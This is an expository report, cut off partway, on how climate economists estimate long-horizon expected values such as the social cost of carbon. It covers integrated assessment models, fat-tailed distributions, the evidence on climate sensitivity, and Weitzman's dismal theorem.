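# Estimating long-horizon expected values under fat tails, ambiguity and random shocks

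## The quantity to be estimated and the kinds of uncertainty in it

A long-horizon expected value is a single number that summarizes uncertain consequences spread over a century or more. Governments use such numbers when they set rules on carbon dioxide emissions, and economists use the same methods to estimate what protection against a rare catastrophe is worth. The number is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It can depend almost entirely on extreme outcomes whose probability shrinks only slowly as they get worse (a fat tail), on probabilities that nobody has good grounds to trust (ambiguity), or on random shocks that accumulate from decade to decade. Most of the worked cases come from climate economics, where economists developed and debated the methods.

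### Expected value, expected utility and present value

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A bet that leaves a household with either $50,000 or $150,000 a year, at even odds, has an expected value of $100,000. Few households would give up a sure $100,000 for it, because the $50,000 they might lose matters more to them than the $50,000 they might gain. Expected utility accounts for this by converting each outcome into welfare before averaging.

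The usual conversion is a power function, which Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, gives as the typical choice in this field:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here c is consumption and η is a positive number; at η = 1 the logarithm of c replaces the function. The slope of the function, c^(−η), is marginal utility, the welfare gained from one more unit of consumption. The parameter η is relative risk aversion, which economists call constant here because it is the same at every level of consumption. With η = 2, doubling consumption cuts marginal utility to a quarter, and the household in the example would value its bet the same as a sure $75,000.

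In this function η also determines how much less a dollar counts when it goes to a richer generation. A model need not use η for both this comparison and risk aversion, so the same value can have different meanings in different models. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, use η only to compare generations and state that it does not represent risk aversion in their model.

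Effects at different dates also need a common unit. The present value of a future sum is the amount that is worth as much today. At a discount rate of 1% a year, $100 of damage a century from now has a present value of $37; at 3% it is about $5. The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the future harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. For a ton emitted in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus get $66 in their DICE baseline, $485 with a constant discount rate of 1%, and $32 with a constant rate of 5%. Much of the apparent disagreement between published estimates comes from the choice of discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* reports a mean of $185 at a near-term rate of 2%, nearly three times the DICE baseline, but Barrage and Nordhaus get $176 at a constant 2%.

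### Integrated assessment models

No one can observe the harm done by a single ton, so economists calculate it with an integrated assessment model, a computer model that joins the economy, emissions, the climate and damages. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which William Nordhaus first built around 1990. In the 2023 version, which treats the world as one economy and moves in five-year steps, the calculation runs as follows:

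1. Capital, labor and productivity determine world output.
2. Output, multiplied by the emissions per unit of output and reduced by whatever share policy prevents, gives emissions.
3. A carbon-cycle module works out how much of the gas stays in the air, and a climate module turns the concentration into warming, with a lag.
4. A damage function turns warming into a lost fraction of output. It is quadratic: the loss grows with the square of the temperature increase.
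5. What remains after damage and the cost of cutting emissions goes to consumption and investment. The model converts consumption per person into utility, multiplies by population, discounts and adds up over time.

The social cost of carbon is the change in this total caused by emitting a little more carbon dioxide in a given year, expressed in dollars of consumption. The estimate depends heavily on step 4, which has the weakest support. Barrage and Nordhaus put the loss at 3.1% of output for 3°C of warming. Of this, 1.6 percentage points come from a synthesis of published studies, 1 from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 from the modelers' judgment about what the studies leave out.

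*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) recounts that the US government's Interagency Working Group used DICE together with two other models, FUND and PAGE. FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution), which Richard Tol created and now develops with David Anthoff, divides the world into 16 regions and runs year by year from 1950 to 2300. Chris Hope at Cambridge created PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect), which supplied the figures for the Stern Review, the British government's 2007 study of climate economics. PAGE's inputs are probability distributions, and the model runs many thousands of times with different draws from them.

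### Why best guesses give the wrong average

It might seem that a modeler could skip all those runs, set every input to its mean and read off the answer. Suppose that damage equals warming squared. If warming will be 3°C for certain, damage is 9. Now suppose a 90% chance of 2.5°C and a 10% chance of 7.5°C. Mean warming is still 3°C, but expected damage is

0.9 × 6.25 + 0.1 × 56.25 = 11.25

The best guess is a fifth below the expected value, and exactly half of the expected value comes from the one-in-ten hot case. With squared damage, the shortfall always equals the variance of warming, here 2.25. A steeper damage function increases the shortfall. If damage rose with the fourth power of warming, the best guess would be 81 and the expected value about 352, with nine-tenths of it from the hot case.

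This is an instance of Jensen's inequality (1906): when a function curves upward, the average of its outputs exceeds its output at the average input. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014), a paper on bank risk, explains that such a function stretches high values more than low ones. For a function that curves downward, such as utility, the inequality reverses, so calculating utility from a best guess of the future overstates its expected utility. The problem can also arise within a single model run. The temperature in a DICE-style damage function is already an average over the planet and over some decades, so the function gives the damage from average warming. *Economic consequences of the spatial and temporal variability of climate change* (2023) proposes a replacement that gives the average damage from warming that varies by place and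 time.

How large is the error in a full model? Nordhaus tested the 2016 version of DICE by letting five inputs vary, among them productivity growth, climate sensitivity and the damage coefficient. Best guesses gave a social cost of carbon of $30.0 a ton; the average over 3,125 equally likely combinations was $34.5. That is a modest correction, though the method had a part in it. Nordhaus cut each distribution into fifths and used one representative value for each fifth, so no run contained a one-in-a-hundred value of any input. (A check with a fitted approximation and random sampling gave similar results.)

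PAGE produces a far more skewed distribution. *New Insights from the PAGE09 Model* (Hope, 2011) reports a mean of $106 and a median of $51 from 100,000 runs. The top 1% of runs contribute $22 of the mean, about a fifth. In those runs, the extra emissions bring forward a sudden large loss, such as the melting of an ice sheet. DICE's smooth quadratic curve does not include such events.

In the squared-damage example, half the expected damage comes from the 7.5°C case. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated their damage function for warming of up to 4°C and consider it ill-suited to anything higher, so their calibration does not support that half of the estimate.

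### Four kinds of uncertainty

In 1921 two economists separately questioned whether every uncertain prospect has a usable probability. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, used "risk" for situations with measurable odds and "uncertainty" for the rest. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, argued that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that the amount of evidence behind a probability is separate from the probability itself.

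Current work divides Knight's second category further. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, distinguish risk within a model, where the probabilities are known; ambiguity across models, where nobody knows how much weight each model deserves; and misspecification, where the models have flaws of unknown form. Risk in this sense covers both fixed but unknown quantities and shocks that keep arriving. These behave so differently in a long calculation that this report treats them separately, for a total of four kinds of uncertainty.

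*An unknown fixed parameter.* Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It has one true value, which scientists do not know; in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. A modeler therefore draws one value and keeps it for the whole run. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) runs a version of DICE with a different climate module over a range of climate parameters consistent with past observations. In a scenario that overshoots 1.5°C, it finds that the 95th percentile of the social cost of carbon is five times the 5th percentile.

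*Recurring shocks.* Even if every parameter were known, some years would be hotter than the trend and some cooler. Calel, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature variability implies greater economic damages from climate change*, added such fluctuations to a simple climate model and passed the results through a damage function. Under high emissions, total damage was $486 trillion without fluctuations; with them, there was a 5% chance that it would exceed $563 trillion. A planner would pay $32 trillion to eliminate the fluctuations alone, and $46 trillion if climate sensitivity was also uncertain, because a high sensitivity raises both average warming and the fluctuations around it. Yet Calel and colleagues expect the fluctuations to have little effect on the social cost of carbon, since they would be much the same with or without one more ton of emissions.

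*Ambiguity across models.* Barnett and colleagues take the response of temperature to emissions from 144 climate models and start by giving each the same weight, but they do not treat those weights as correct. The ambiguity is greater for damage estimates. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the damage function the most contested object in the literature on integrated assessment. DICE puts the loss at 3°C at 3.1% of world output, while *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature* puts it at 10%. When Barrage and Nordhaus try an alternative function with a 9% loss, their estimate for 2020 becomes $124 a ton. One could average the candidates, but the data do not determine the weights.

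*Misspecification.* Oceans and land absorb a smaller share of carbon emissions as total emissions grow. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models in which 30% of a release of 100 billion tons of carbon was still in the air after a century, against 70% of a release of 5,000 billion tons. Earlier versions of DICE, and most other integrated assessment models, left this effect out. Their carbon cycles were linear, so the share of each ton that stayed in the air did not depend on how much people had already emitted. Reweighting a set of linear models could not have corrected this error, since all of them shared it. The new DICE module lets absorption weaken, but it still tracks the detailed models poorly for very large releases.

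The boundaries between these kinds of uncertainty depend on what the analyst assumes. Calel and colleagues treated climate sensitivity as risk by giving it a single distribution, bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Cai notes that the literature contains many rival distributions for it and no clear reason to choose one. An analyst who accepts this point faces ambiguity about the same parameter.

### What a long horizon adds

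Over a few years most of these errors stay small, and the larger ones soon become apparent. Over a century the calculation extends beyond the range of the data. The linear carbon cycle looked like an acceptable simplification, but its defect matters most for emissions far above those in the historical record. Damage functions have the same weakness. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed adding a high-power term to the DICE function so that the world would lose half its output at 6°C. The added term is negligible at 1 or 2°C, so the two versions are hard to distinguish using experience to date. At 6°C the 2023 quadratic, extended beyond its intended range, gives a loss of about 12%.

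Small errors in a growth rate compound into large errors in long-run output. For growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100, Nordhaus used an expert survey with a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. At the mean rate, output per person multiplies by 6.3 over the 90 years. It multiplies by 2.3 if growth is one standard deviation lower and by 16.7 if growth is one standard deviation higher. The average of the low and high cases is 9.5, well above the 6.3 at the mean rate. This is Jensen's inequality again, and it is why Nordhaus found that best guesses greatly understate long-run output.

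Over long horizons, an error in a fixed parameter has a much larger effect than independent recurring shocks of similar size. If the growth rate is wrong by one point every year, output after 90 years is off by a factor of about 2.5. If growth instead suffers independent yearly shocks with a standard deviation of one point, good and bad years mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 10%. Shocks that persist from year to year fall in between.

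Long-horizon estimates are also slow to correct. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether a forecast was right, but estimates of climate sensitivity took decades to narrow. A 1979 assessment led by Jule Charney gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same range as likely in 2013; the narrower range came only in 2021. Barnett and colleagues leave learning about the climate response out of their calculations because it has been so slow. How much the delay matters depends on the question. In a small test with DICE, Nordhaus compared learning the true parameters in 2015 with learning them in 2050. The later date raised the best carbon price for 2015 only from $34 to $36 a ton, but the earlier knowledge was worth $3.7 trillion in discounted consumption. Nordhaus adds that sharp discontinuities in the climate or the economy, which the test did not include, could change the result.

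## Choosing probability distributions and judging their tails

In Hope's runs of PAGE, the top 1% of outcomes accounted for a fifth of the mean social cost of carbon. How much these extreme outcomes contribute depends on how fast probabilities fall as outcomes get worse, which is largely determined by the distribution a modeler chooses for each uncertain input. Two distributions can agree closely over the range of commonly observed values and still have very different means because their tails differ.

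### Thin, heavy and fat tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its center. In a thin tail, the chance of exceeding x falls exponentially or faster, as it does in the normal distribution. In a fat tail it falls only as a power of x:

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α) for large x

Here C is a constant and α is the tail index. Doubling x halves the chance if α is 1 and quarters it if α is 2, so a lower index means a fatter tail. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) call a tail "heavy" only if it falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law. The lognormal distribution, which is normal on a logarithmic scale, has such a tail.

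The tail index α determines which averages are finite. Outcomes between x and 2x are about x in size and have a probability proportional to x^(−α), so they add an amount proportional to x^(1−α) to the mean. At α = 1 each doubling of x adds the same amount, and below 1 each adds more than the last, so the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. By the same reasoning, applied to squared outcomes, the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less.

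*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for warming by the end of this century. One is exponential, with P(T > t) = e^(−t/2). The other is Pareto, with P(T > t) = (1 + t)^(−4/3) and hence a tail index of 4/3. Pindyck chose the parameters so that both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C.

| Warming above | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
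| 3°C | 22% | 16% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 15°C | 0.055% | 2.5% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Mean warming is 2°C under the exponential and 3°C under the Pareto. Outcomes above 10°C supply 4% of the first mean and 59% of the second. If damage equals the square of warming, expected damage is 8 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. Pindyck knew of no data that would show which distribution is right. (Pindyck also uses "fat" more widely than Conte and Kelly, for any tail that falls more slowly than an exponential, which takes in the lognormal.)

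Many sources describe a tail by its probability density instead of by the chance of exceeding x. The density is the rate at which that chance falls, so its exponent is one higher than the tail index. Pindyck's Pareto distribution, for example, has a density that falls as x^(−7/3) and a tail index of 4/3. A density that falls as x^(−2) has a tail index of 1 and therefore an infinite mean, but a reader who mistakes the 2 for the tail index will conclude that the mean is finite.

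### How fat tails arise from thin ones

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself warm the planet by about 1.2°C. That warming melts ice and alters clouds, which changes the temperature again. If these feedbacks account for a fraction f of the final warming S, then S = 1.2 + f·S, or

S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this formula to explain why estimates of climate sensitivity have long upper tails. A symmetric error in the feedback f produces a very lopsided error in the warming S. In their illustration, f is normally distributed with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of feedback studies of climate models. S is 3.4°C when f is at its mean, 2.0°C when f is two standard deviations lower, and 13°C when f is two standard deviations higher.

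For S to exceed a large value s, f must lie between 1 − 1.2/s and 1. This interval has a width of 1.2/s, and the normal density is nearly constant across it, so the chance that S exceeds s is proportional to 1/s. S therefore has a power-law tail with an index of 1, and its density falls as S^(−2). In their survey, Conte and Kelly give the tail index as 2, which is the exponent of the density, and mention only that the variance is infinite, although the mean is infinite too.

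Over any physically relevant range, the tail of S is thinner than its index of 1 suggests, which limits what a modeler should infer from the index. With Roe and Baker's illustrative values, S has a 3.5% chance of exceeding 10°C and a 0.9% chance of exceeding 20°C. That is nearly a fourfold drop, whereas an index of 1 implies that the probability halves each time the threshold doubles. The drop comes close to a halving only beyond about 100°C.

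The result also depends on the normal distribution having some density right up to f = 1. Roe and Baker attribute the extreme tail to their choice of a normal distribution. If f cannot exceed 0.9, S cannot exceed 12°C and the fat tail disappears. At f = 1 and above, the formula describes runaway warming, which Roe and Baker call unphysical.

They also concluded that better knowledge of feedbacks would do little to narrow the estimates of sensitivity. Hannart and colleagues (2009) replied that, on the same assumptions, a smaller spread in feedbacks narrows the spread in sensitivity almost in proportion. The formula shows where the disagreement came from. Keep the mean of f at 0.65 and halve its standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10:

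- The middle 68% of the distribution shrinks from 2.2–8.0°C to 2.7–4.8°C.
- The chance of a value above 8°C, runaway cases included, falls from 16% to 2%.
- The chance of a value between 4.5 and 8°C stays at 18%.

Roe and Baker were right about the interval they had stressed, from 4.5 to 8°C, just above the IPCC's range at the time. Hannart and colleagues had the better argument about the width of the whole range. Roe and Armour (2011) later re-examined the assumptions and pointed out that observations and simulations both yield highly skewed distributions.

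The same arithmetic applies whenever we divide by a small, uncertain quantity. Conte and Kelly give the example of heavy metals, which accumulate in the environment and decay slowly. With steady emissions, the eventual stock equals yearly emissions divided by the decay rate, so thin-tailed uncertainty about the rate can produce a fat-tailed distribution for the stock.

Mixing thin-tailed distributions can also produce a fat tail. Suppose we know that warming is exponentially distributed, with P(T > t) = e^(−λt), but don't know λ. Let λ follow a gamma distribution (a thin-tailed distribution over positive numbers) with shape 4/3 and scale 1. Averaging over λ gives P(T > t) = (1 + t)^(−4/3), which is Pindyck's Pareto distribution. Small values of λ are improbable, but they account for nearly all of the probability of very high temperatures. A normal distribution with an unknown variance behaves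 similarly, and Martin Weitzman used that case to argue that the tail stays fat despite learning.

The product of many independent positive factors is roughly lognormal, so its tail is heavy but not fat. Repeated random growth leads to a power law under some further conditions, for instance if sizes cannot fall below a floor. Conte and Kelly cite an estimate that city populations have a tail index of about 1. They suggest that this helps explain hurricane losses, because storm intensity looks thin-tailed but the number of people and buildings in a storm's path does not.

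Epidemics can have fat tails because a few people or places with very many contacts cause a large share of infections. If contacts follow a power law, even a sparse network is highly vulnerable to an outbreak. The evidence for a power law is mixed. Conte and Kelly describe cellphone data from US counties in which contact rates were fat-tailed and rose with COVID-19 cases and deaths. They also describe an earlier comparison of contact networks that found exponential patterns.

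### Diagnosing a tail from data

A quick first check for fat tails is to compare the most extreme observations. Conte and Kelly observe that in thin-tailed data a new record is usually close to the old one. The lowest central pressure measured in any hurricane, 872 hectopascals in Patricia in 2015, was about 1% below the previous record. The gaps are larger for damage. After adjustment for growth in what storms can destroy, Katrina did 10% more damage than the second most damaging hurricane since 1980, which did 44% more than the third.

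The mean-excess plot applies this idea to data. For each threshold u, it shows the average amount by which the observations above u exceed it. This average is the same at every threshold for an exponential distribution but rises in a straight line for a Pareto, so an upward slope at high thresholds is evidence of a fat tail. If warming is known to have passed 10°C, for example, the expected further warming is 2°C under Pindyck's exponential distribution and 33°C under his Pareto.

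To estimate the index itself, statisticians fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts y above a high threshold u:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ means a fat tail with index 1/ξ, zero gives the exponential, and a negative ξ means outcomes have a maximum. A theorem justifies this choice by showing that, for a very wide class of distributions, the part above a threshold approaches this form as the threshold rises. The analyst can therefore estimate the tail without knowing the distribution of ordinary outcomes. The same tools work on simulation output.

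Under the best-fitting normal distribution, only 1% of US hurricanes should cause more than $31.1 billion in damage. Conte and Kelly report that three of the 71 most recent storms up to 2017 exceeded that level. If the normal distribution were correct, three or more would do so about 3.5% of the time. The fit therefore looks poor, but the evidence comes from three storms and doesn't count against thin-tailed distributions that allow larger extremes. In *An Imperfect Storm*, Conte and Kelly (2016) ran two formal tests, and both rejected thin tails at the 95% confidence level after corrections for inflation, population and income. Their point estimates imply a finite mean and an infinite variance, which corresponds to a tail index between 1 and 2. Daspit and Das, who concentrated on choosing the threshold, also found a fat tail (a positive ξ).

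The usual estimate of the tail index α from the k largest observations has a standard error of about α/√k, even if the power law holds exactly above the threshold. With ten storms and a true index of 1.5, the standard error is nearly 0.5, so it would be unsurprising to get an estimate of 1, which implies an infinite mean, or 2, above which the variance is finite. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 takes a hundred storms above the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds observations from the middle of the distribution, which can make the fit to the tail worse. Conte and Kelly found little guidance on where to set the threshold. Disaster researchers often have only a few hundred observations in total, and they usually try several thresholds and compare the results.

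Data collection methods can make a tail look fatter or thinner than it is. To value environmental goods such as endangered species, economists ask people what they would pay. In one such study that Conte and Kelly discuss, 34% of respondents accepted a price of $1,000 when they had to answer yes or no, but only 3% offered that much when they named their own figure. The original researchers attributed the high answers to the suggested price. Conte and Kelly mention another possibility, that people with extreme values leave the open-ended question blank.

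Losses from cyberattacks appear to have even fatter tails than hurricane damage. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2025), as reported in Mostly Optimal's *infinite moments*, found tail indices below 1 in every type of cyber data they examined. With an index that low, the average of past losses does not converge. At an index of 0.8, for example, a hundred times as much data typically makes the average about three times as large. The mean-excess plot also fails, because the average above any threshold is infinite in the fitted distribution but always finite in a sample. Real losses have an upper limit because the world's wealth is finite, but an estimate below 1 shows that few or none of the observed losses have come near it, so past averages are a poor guide to future ones.

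### The evidence on climate sensitivity

There is no such sample for climate sensitivity, because there is only one Earth. The IPCC gives a probability of at least 66% to its "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C, and at least 90% to its "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C. Its 2007 report had narrowed the likely range by raising the lower end from 1.5 to 2°C, but the 2013 report lowered it back to 1.5°C.

Ranges like these do not determine the shape of the tail. Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness*, represent the IPCC's 2021 assessment by a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3.3°C and a standard deviation of 0.8°C. This distribution gives a 3.2% chance of exceeding 5°C and about a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 10°C. If the chance of exceeding 5°C stays at 3.2% but probabilities above 5°C fall as a power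 law with index 2, the chance of exceeding 10°C becomes 0.8%, about 8,000 times as large. The new distribution fits the IPCC's ranges equally well. When Conte and Kelly wrote their survey, they knew of no study that had tested whether the published distributions fall exponentially or as a power law.

A study's starting assumptions also shape its tail. Most studies that estimate sensitivity from the temperature record begin with a uniform prior, which spreads the initial probability evenly, but the tail depends on which quantity the prior is uniform over. A prior uniform in S gives equal weight to the intervals from 5 to 10°C and from 10 to 15°C. These correspond to feedbacks f from 0.76 to 0.88 and from 0.88 to 0.92, so the prior puts three times as much probability into each unit of f in the higher interval. Roe and Baker's distribution corresponds to a prior uniform in f, which gives high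 sensitivities much less weight.

Much of the newest evidence concerns the transient climate response, the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. It is lower than the equilibrium sensitivity because the deep ocean is still warming. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) applies the relationship between past warming and transient response in 31 climate models to observed warming through 2024. Its estimate is 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C, only slightly higher than with data through 2019. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.9 to 2.6°C. Gyuleva and colleagues argue that natural variability, including a cool eastern Pacific, reduced the warming of recent decades and so biased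 earlier estimates low. They also use satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the planet, whose trends resemble those in the more sensitive models. Boardman and colleagues smooth the data over 11 years and do not account for slower variability, so their method does not correct for this bias. However, Gyuleva and colleagues' correction assumes that natural variability explains at least part of the mismatch between models and observations in the Pacific, which could instead come entirely from an error the models share.

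Estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity still vary around the IPCC's 3°C. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, combine the natural fluctuations of global temperature with the response of models to carbon dioxide, and center their estimate on 3.00°C. *Estimating Earth's Temperature Response with Transformed and Augmented OLS* (2026) applies a regression method from econometrics to 165 years of data and gets a value below 3°C. The method treats every relationship as linear and so leaves out any feedback that strengthens with warming, which makes the result weak evidence against a high sensitivity. Boardman and colleagues also cite recent estimates of 2.2°C, from the historical record, and 4.5°C, from an argument about how much sunlight the planet reflects. These results mostly concern the center of the distribution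 and do not establish how fast the upper tail falls.

Further observation will help least with the upper tail of climate sensitivity. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier, 2025) simulates future records of temperature and ocean heat for worlds with different true sensitivities, then estimates the sensitivity from each record. In a low-sensitivity world, data through 2100 bring the central estimate within 7% of the truth and narrow the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile to 1.2°C. If the true value is about 5°C, the estimate is still off by 16% and the range is 2.9°C wide. The transient response is easy to learn in either world, but high equilibrium sensitivity depends on slow warming of the deep ocean, little of which happens this century.

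A policymaker must combine such evidence with existing beliefs. *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (Freeman et al., 2026) works through an example in which a policymaker starts with a lognormal distribution for climate sensitivity, with a mean and standard deviation of 2°C, and then reads only one of the 2013 and 2021 IPCC reports. Bayes' rule averages the policymaker's distribution with the report's on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the narrower one. In this model, willingness to pay to prevent all climate damage rises with the mean of squared sensitivity, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean.

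| Policymaker's beliefs | Mean | Chance above 6°C | Mean of squared sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 2.0°C | 4.1% | 8.0 |
| After the 2013 report | 2.5°C | 1.7% | 7.6 |
| After the 2021 report | 3.1°C | 0.1% | 10.1 |

Either report raises expected warming and shrinks the upper tail. After the 2013 report, the smaller tail outweighs the higher mean, so the policymaker expects more warming but would pay slightly less to prevent it. After the 2021 report, the higher mean outweighs the smaller tail, so the policymaker would pay more. For a policymaker with no prior beliefs who simply adopted each report in turn, the mean of squared sensitivity would instead fall, from 14.2 under the 2013 report to 11.5 under the 2021 report.

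The tail shrinks because combining two lognormal distributions in this way always gives a narrower lognormal, so no report could leave this policymaker with a fat tail. Evidence about feedbacks may not thin a fat tail. In Roe and Baker's formula, all very high sensitivities correspond to values of f just below 1, so an imprecise measurement of f can hardly distinguish 20°C from 40°C. Such a measurement lowers the probability of both by about the same factor and leaves the tail index unchanged. If the policymaker's prior had an index of 2 or less, the mean of squared sensitivity would be infinite before and after reading either report, and the policymaker could not use the model to rank the two reports.

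## Checking that the expected value is finite, and what to do when it is not

A computer will return an average for any set of simulated outcomes, even when the true mean of the distribution is infinite. A modeler therefore has to check mathematically that the expected value is finite. For expected welfare, this depends on how fast probabilities fall as outcomes get worse, how fast consumption falls as outcomes get worse, and how steeply welfare falls with consumption. Martin Weitzman argued that standard statistical assumptions make the expected value of protecting the future infinite, which set off a long dispute among climate economists.

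### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compares the present with a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption, after climate damage, is C. The theorem concerns the stochastic discount factor M, the value today of one extra unit of future consumption. With power utility its expected value is

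E[M] = β · E[C^(−η)]

where β is the weight on future utility. An extra unit is worth most if the future is poor, so low values of C can dominate this expectation. The argument has five steps.

1. Let y = ln C follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If both are known, E[M] = β · exp(−ηm + η²s²/2), which is finite. With η = 2, uncertainty multiplies E[M] by e^(2s²). This factor is 1.6 when s is 0.5, 7.4 when s is 1, and about 3,000 when s is 2.
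2. Now suppose that nobody knows s. The analyst starts with a prior distribution proportional to s^(−k), where k can be any positive number. A larger k puts less weight on large values of s.
3. The analyst sees n independent observations of y and updates by Bayes' rule. For large s, the updated density falls as s^(−(n+k)).
4. Averaging the normal distribution over the possible values of s gives a Student-t distribution for y, which is bell-shaped but has power-law tails. Far below the center its density falls as |y|^(−(n+k)), so the tail index is n + k − 1.
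5. Marginal utility is e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls, while the density shrinks only as a power. Their product eventually grows without limit, and E[M] is infinite.

The power law here applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail far more extreme than it would be if consumption itself followed a power law. Doubling a negative y turns a fall to a hundredth of present consumption into a fall to a ten-thousandth.

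The same result holds even if we replace the normal distribution with one in which y can fall only a fixed number of standard deviations below its mean, because the standard deviation has no upper limit. It also holds if we replace power utility with any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero.

Both halves of the theorem have earlier sources. Michael Schwarz proved in a 1999 dissertation that an unknown spread produces the power-law tail in step 4. John Geweke showed in 2001 that power utility gives infinite expectations under several such distributions. Millner credits Weitzman with combining the two results and interpreting them for climate economics in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013).

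### Why more data do not remove the infinity

Additional observations raise n, so the density in step 4 falls as a higher power. Marginal utility grows exponentially, so its growth still outpaces the fall in density, however large n is. A larger n only changes how poor the future must be before that happens.

Suppose η = 2, k = 1 and the observations have a standard deviation of 0.5. As consumption falls below about 60% of the central forecast, the product of density and marginal utility at first shrinks. With ten observations, it starts to grow again when consumption reaches 1/148 of the forecast. With a hundred observations, it doesn't grow again until consumption reaches about 2 × 10^(−22) of the forecast, a level with no physical meaning.

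The table shows how this affects expected marginal utility, measured as a ratio to marginal utility at the central forecast. Each row sets a floor for consumption and holds marginal utility constant below it. If s were known to be 0.5, the ratio without a floor would be 1.6.

| Floor, as a share of the central forecast | 10 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
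| 0.0001% | 75 | 1.7 |
| No floor | infinite | infinite |

The estimate converges to its true value as data accumulate if the floor on consumption stays fixed, but for any given amount of data, a low enough floor makes the estimate arbitrarily large. An analyst can safely ignore this effect of the floor with a hundred relevant observations, but not with ten. In practice, the floor's importance therefore depends on how much evidence exists relative to how far consumption could fall.

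Weitzman loosely treats the finding of one scientific or economic study as one observation. He considers climate change a poorly documented risk because the geological record shows no similarly fast release of greenhouse gases. Large asteroid impacts are better documented, since astronomers know something about orbits and the frequency of past collisions.

### A test for convergence

The theorem works with the logarithm of consumption, which climate models do not draw from a distribution directly. Millner derives a test in terms of quantities that they do contain. Suppose that for very high warming T, consumption falls as T^(−γ) and the probability density of warming falls as T^(−g). The number γ is the damage exponent, which is 2 for DICE. With η above 1, utility is then proportional to −T^(γ(η−1)), and multiplying by the density gives a term proportional to T^(γ(η−1)−g). The integral of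 a power of T out to infinity is finite only if the exponent is below −1, so expected utility is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

In terms of the tail index α, the condition is α > γ(η − 1). If eventual warming has the same tail as Roe and Baker's distribution for climate sensitivity (g = 2), expected utility with DICE's damage exponent is finite only for η below 1.5. With the exponent of about 6.7 that Millner takes from Weitzman's later work, η must be below about 1.15. At η = 2, the tail index would have to exceed 2 with DICE's exponent and about 6.7 with Weitzman's.

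Expected marginal utility, the quantity in the dismal theorem, needs a thinner tail than expected utility does to be finite. Marginal utility grows as T^(γη), so the tail index α must exceed γη. With γ = 2 and η = 2, expected utility is finite for any tail index above 2, but expected marginal utility is finite only for an index above 4.

The choice of damage function can decide whether expected utility is finite. Weitzman points out that a model could replace DICE's multiplier 1/(1 + aT²) with exp(−aT²), which is almost the same up to 5°C. With the value of a in the 2008 version of DICE, the original multiplier gives losses of 19% at 10°C, 49% at 20°C and 86% at 50°C, while the exponential gives 21%, 62% and 99.7%. If η exceeds 1, expected utility with the exponential version is not finite for any power-law tail.

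Roe and Baker's distribution comes close to its limiting tail index only beyond about 100°C, and at 100°C the 2008 DICE function still leaves 4% of consumption. The model therefore fails the test because of temperatures at which neither formula describes anything real. A simulation of the same model will still return a finite number, but that number will depend on where the modeler cut off the distribution or on the highest temperature that happened to be drawn.

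### Marginal and total willingness to pay

E[M] is the price of a very small transfer to the future. In 2009, John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, objected that an infinite price for the first unit implies only that the best transfer is larger than zero. Once society has guaranteed the future a little consumption, future marginal utility can no longer become infinite.

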